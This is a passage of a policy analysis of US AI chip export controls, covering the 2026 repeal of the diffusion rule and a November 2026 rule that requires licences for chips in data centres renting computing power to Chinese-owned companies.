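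The decision mattered more to companies' lawyers. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their deals against the diffusion rule, because no legally valid act had excused them from it. The government has five years to bring an export case, so a company that shipped chips without a required licence in June 2025 could in theory face one until June 2030, under a different president. Its reliance on the press release would be a reasonable defence. The danger was remote for most exporters, but much less so for those that had supplied Chinese-owned companies, once BIS declared that its policy had never covered such sales.

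### How the November rule came about

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in August 2026 that a small group in the administration was drafting new controls. These concerned a different way to get American computing power, by renting it from data centres outside China.

A dispute between two cabinet members complicated the drafting. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted tougher controls and had publicly criticised the Commerce Department. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said Trump had approved action three times while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, held it up. That same week Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips.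 New controls became harder to resist after his resignation.

Commerce issued the resulting rule but did not write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing. Agencies rarely disown their own regulations, and the phrase seems meant to signal that Commerce lost a dispute over the rule.

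Trump himself sounded undecided. Hours after the rule came out, he told reporters that he understood "both sides", that acting could cause a "blow-up with China" and that he would make a decision (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). The rule nevertheless took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register printed it. Its citation is 91 FR 74970, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). Like the rule it repealed, it is an interim final rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027.

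### What the repeal removed and what it kept

The new rule deleted the worldwide licence requirement and several exemptions to it. It also deleted entry 4E091 on the control list, so no general export control on model weights remains. The government can still impose export controls on individual models, as it did earlier in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

According to Morrison Foerster, two pieces of Biden's rule survive:

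- **The manufacturing exemption**, formally License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It lets chips move between companies that make or store them without a separate licence for every step.
- **The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.** Before 2025 this control on foreign-made chips applied only to some destinations, and Biden's officials extended it to all of them.

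The second provision was fairly clearly kept because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan. If American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips applied only in certain countries, a control on data centres "wherever located" would not cover many of the chips inside them. The manufacturing exemption helps the industry's supply chain and never drew the objections that the ceilings did. Both provisions are technical, and a drafter would have needed to write them anyway.

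The repeal also explicitly restored the older licence requirements for countries of concern. This ended the confusion from the previous spring, because companies no longer have to work out which parts of a disowned paragraph still apply.

### Five countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there are more likely to end up somewhere they should not. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

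Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt in all five countries as long as the exporter files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud provider can therefore fill a data centre in Johor with Nvidia chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption makes some sense if the worry is who controls the chips, because Washington has more hold over an American company than over a Malaysian one. But it also gives American providers a considerable commercial advantage, which the Malaysian government will probably see as deliberate.

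Under the rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the export control system or sanctions on companies.

### Renting computing power

Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export. The customer receives the results of a calculation, and the chip stays where it is. BIS confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent time on thousands of them in another country.

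Biden's rule had closed part of this gap indirectly. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS controlled the weights of the largest models and presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an illegal export of those weights. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it stopped enforcing that restriction too.

The November rule made the licence for the chip depend on who will use the data centre, rather than declaring renting to be an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies that are based in an embargoed country or Macau, or have an ultimate parent there.

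The threshold equals about 758 H100s, or some 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Suppose a data-centre company in Japan orders 5,000 H100s. If it plans to rent 700 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese firm, the total is 11.1 million TPP and the new control does not apply. If it plans to rent the subsidiary 1,000, the total is 15.8 million, and the supplier needs a licence before shipping any chips for use in that data centre. If the company signs up the subsidiary a year after delivery, it has to get the licence itself, because the rule also covers a later change of use.

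Data centres that share work as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. The rule covers foreign-made servers however little American content they contain. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, because it judged that they do not pose the same danger. The exemption should spare much of the ordinary business of Chinese shopping and video companies, but an inspector may find it hard to tell from outside which programs a rented chip is running.

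The threshold is very low compared with what a frontier model needs. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's rule began to restrict such rentals. The new limit therefore covers much smaller training runs. It also covers companies that only want to run a finished model for many users, which Biden's rule did not restrict.

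The control also has weak points. A Chinese firm could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would be adequate for answering customers' questions. The control also depends on what the supplier knows. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, but a patient buyer can hide its ownership behind several layers of companies.

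Morrison Foerster objected that the drafters had made significant but "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that had served Chinese companies remotely. Operators have good grounds to contest those assertions, because they could rely on BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014.

### How much of Biden's approach has come back

| Subject | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
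|---|---|---|
| Where exporters need a licence for advanced chips | Worldwide, with exemptions | Countries of concern, five more countries, and companies anywhere with a parent in an embargoed country |
| Limits on quantity | Ceilings for countries and for companies | No ceilings |
| American cloud companies abroad | No more than 7% of computing power in any one middle-group country | Exempt in the five countries if exporters file reports |
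| Renting to Chinese companies | Restricted for training models above 10²⁶ operations | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP, for training or running models |
| Model weights | Licence for the most capable closed models | No general control |

Both rules start from the observation that controls on China alone are evaded through other countries. All five newly listed countries were in Biden's middle group. In May 2025, Trump's officials objected to treating friendly countries as second-class, and 18 months later they treated five of them that way, including a founding member of the network of safety institutes. Defenders of the diffusion rule can fairly say that later events supported the observation behind it.

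Nothing remains of the ceilings, the remedy in Biden's rule. A Polish or Indian company can buy 50,000 chips without a licence as long as it does not serve too many Chinese customers, and an American company can put as much of its computing power in Malaysia as it likes. The November rule instead regulates who uses the chips. It targets smuggling and rentals better than the ceilings did, and it is much stricter on rentals. But it does not address the other worry behind Biden's rule, which was very large clusters in the Gulf states. Their size still depends on individual licences and negotiations between governments.

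If smugglers used Malaysia because exports there needed no licence, they can move to a neighbouring country where exports still need none. The commerce secretary can then add that country to the list of five, which may gradually grow to resemble Biden's middle group. A worldwide licence requirement avoids this problem but burdens thousands of honest buyers.

Much depends on how the rule is enforced. The agency that will enforce it did not write it, and works under a secretary who reportedly tried to stop the rule. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.
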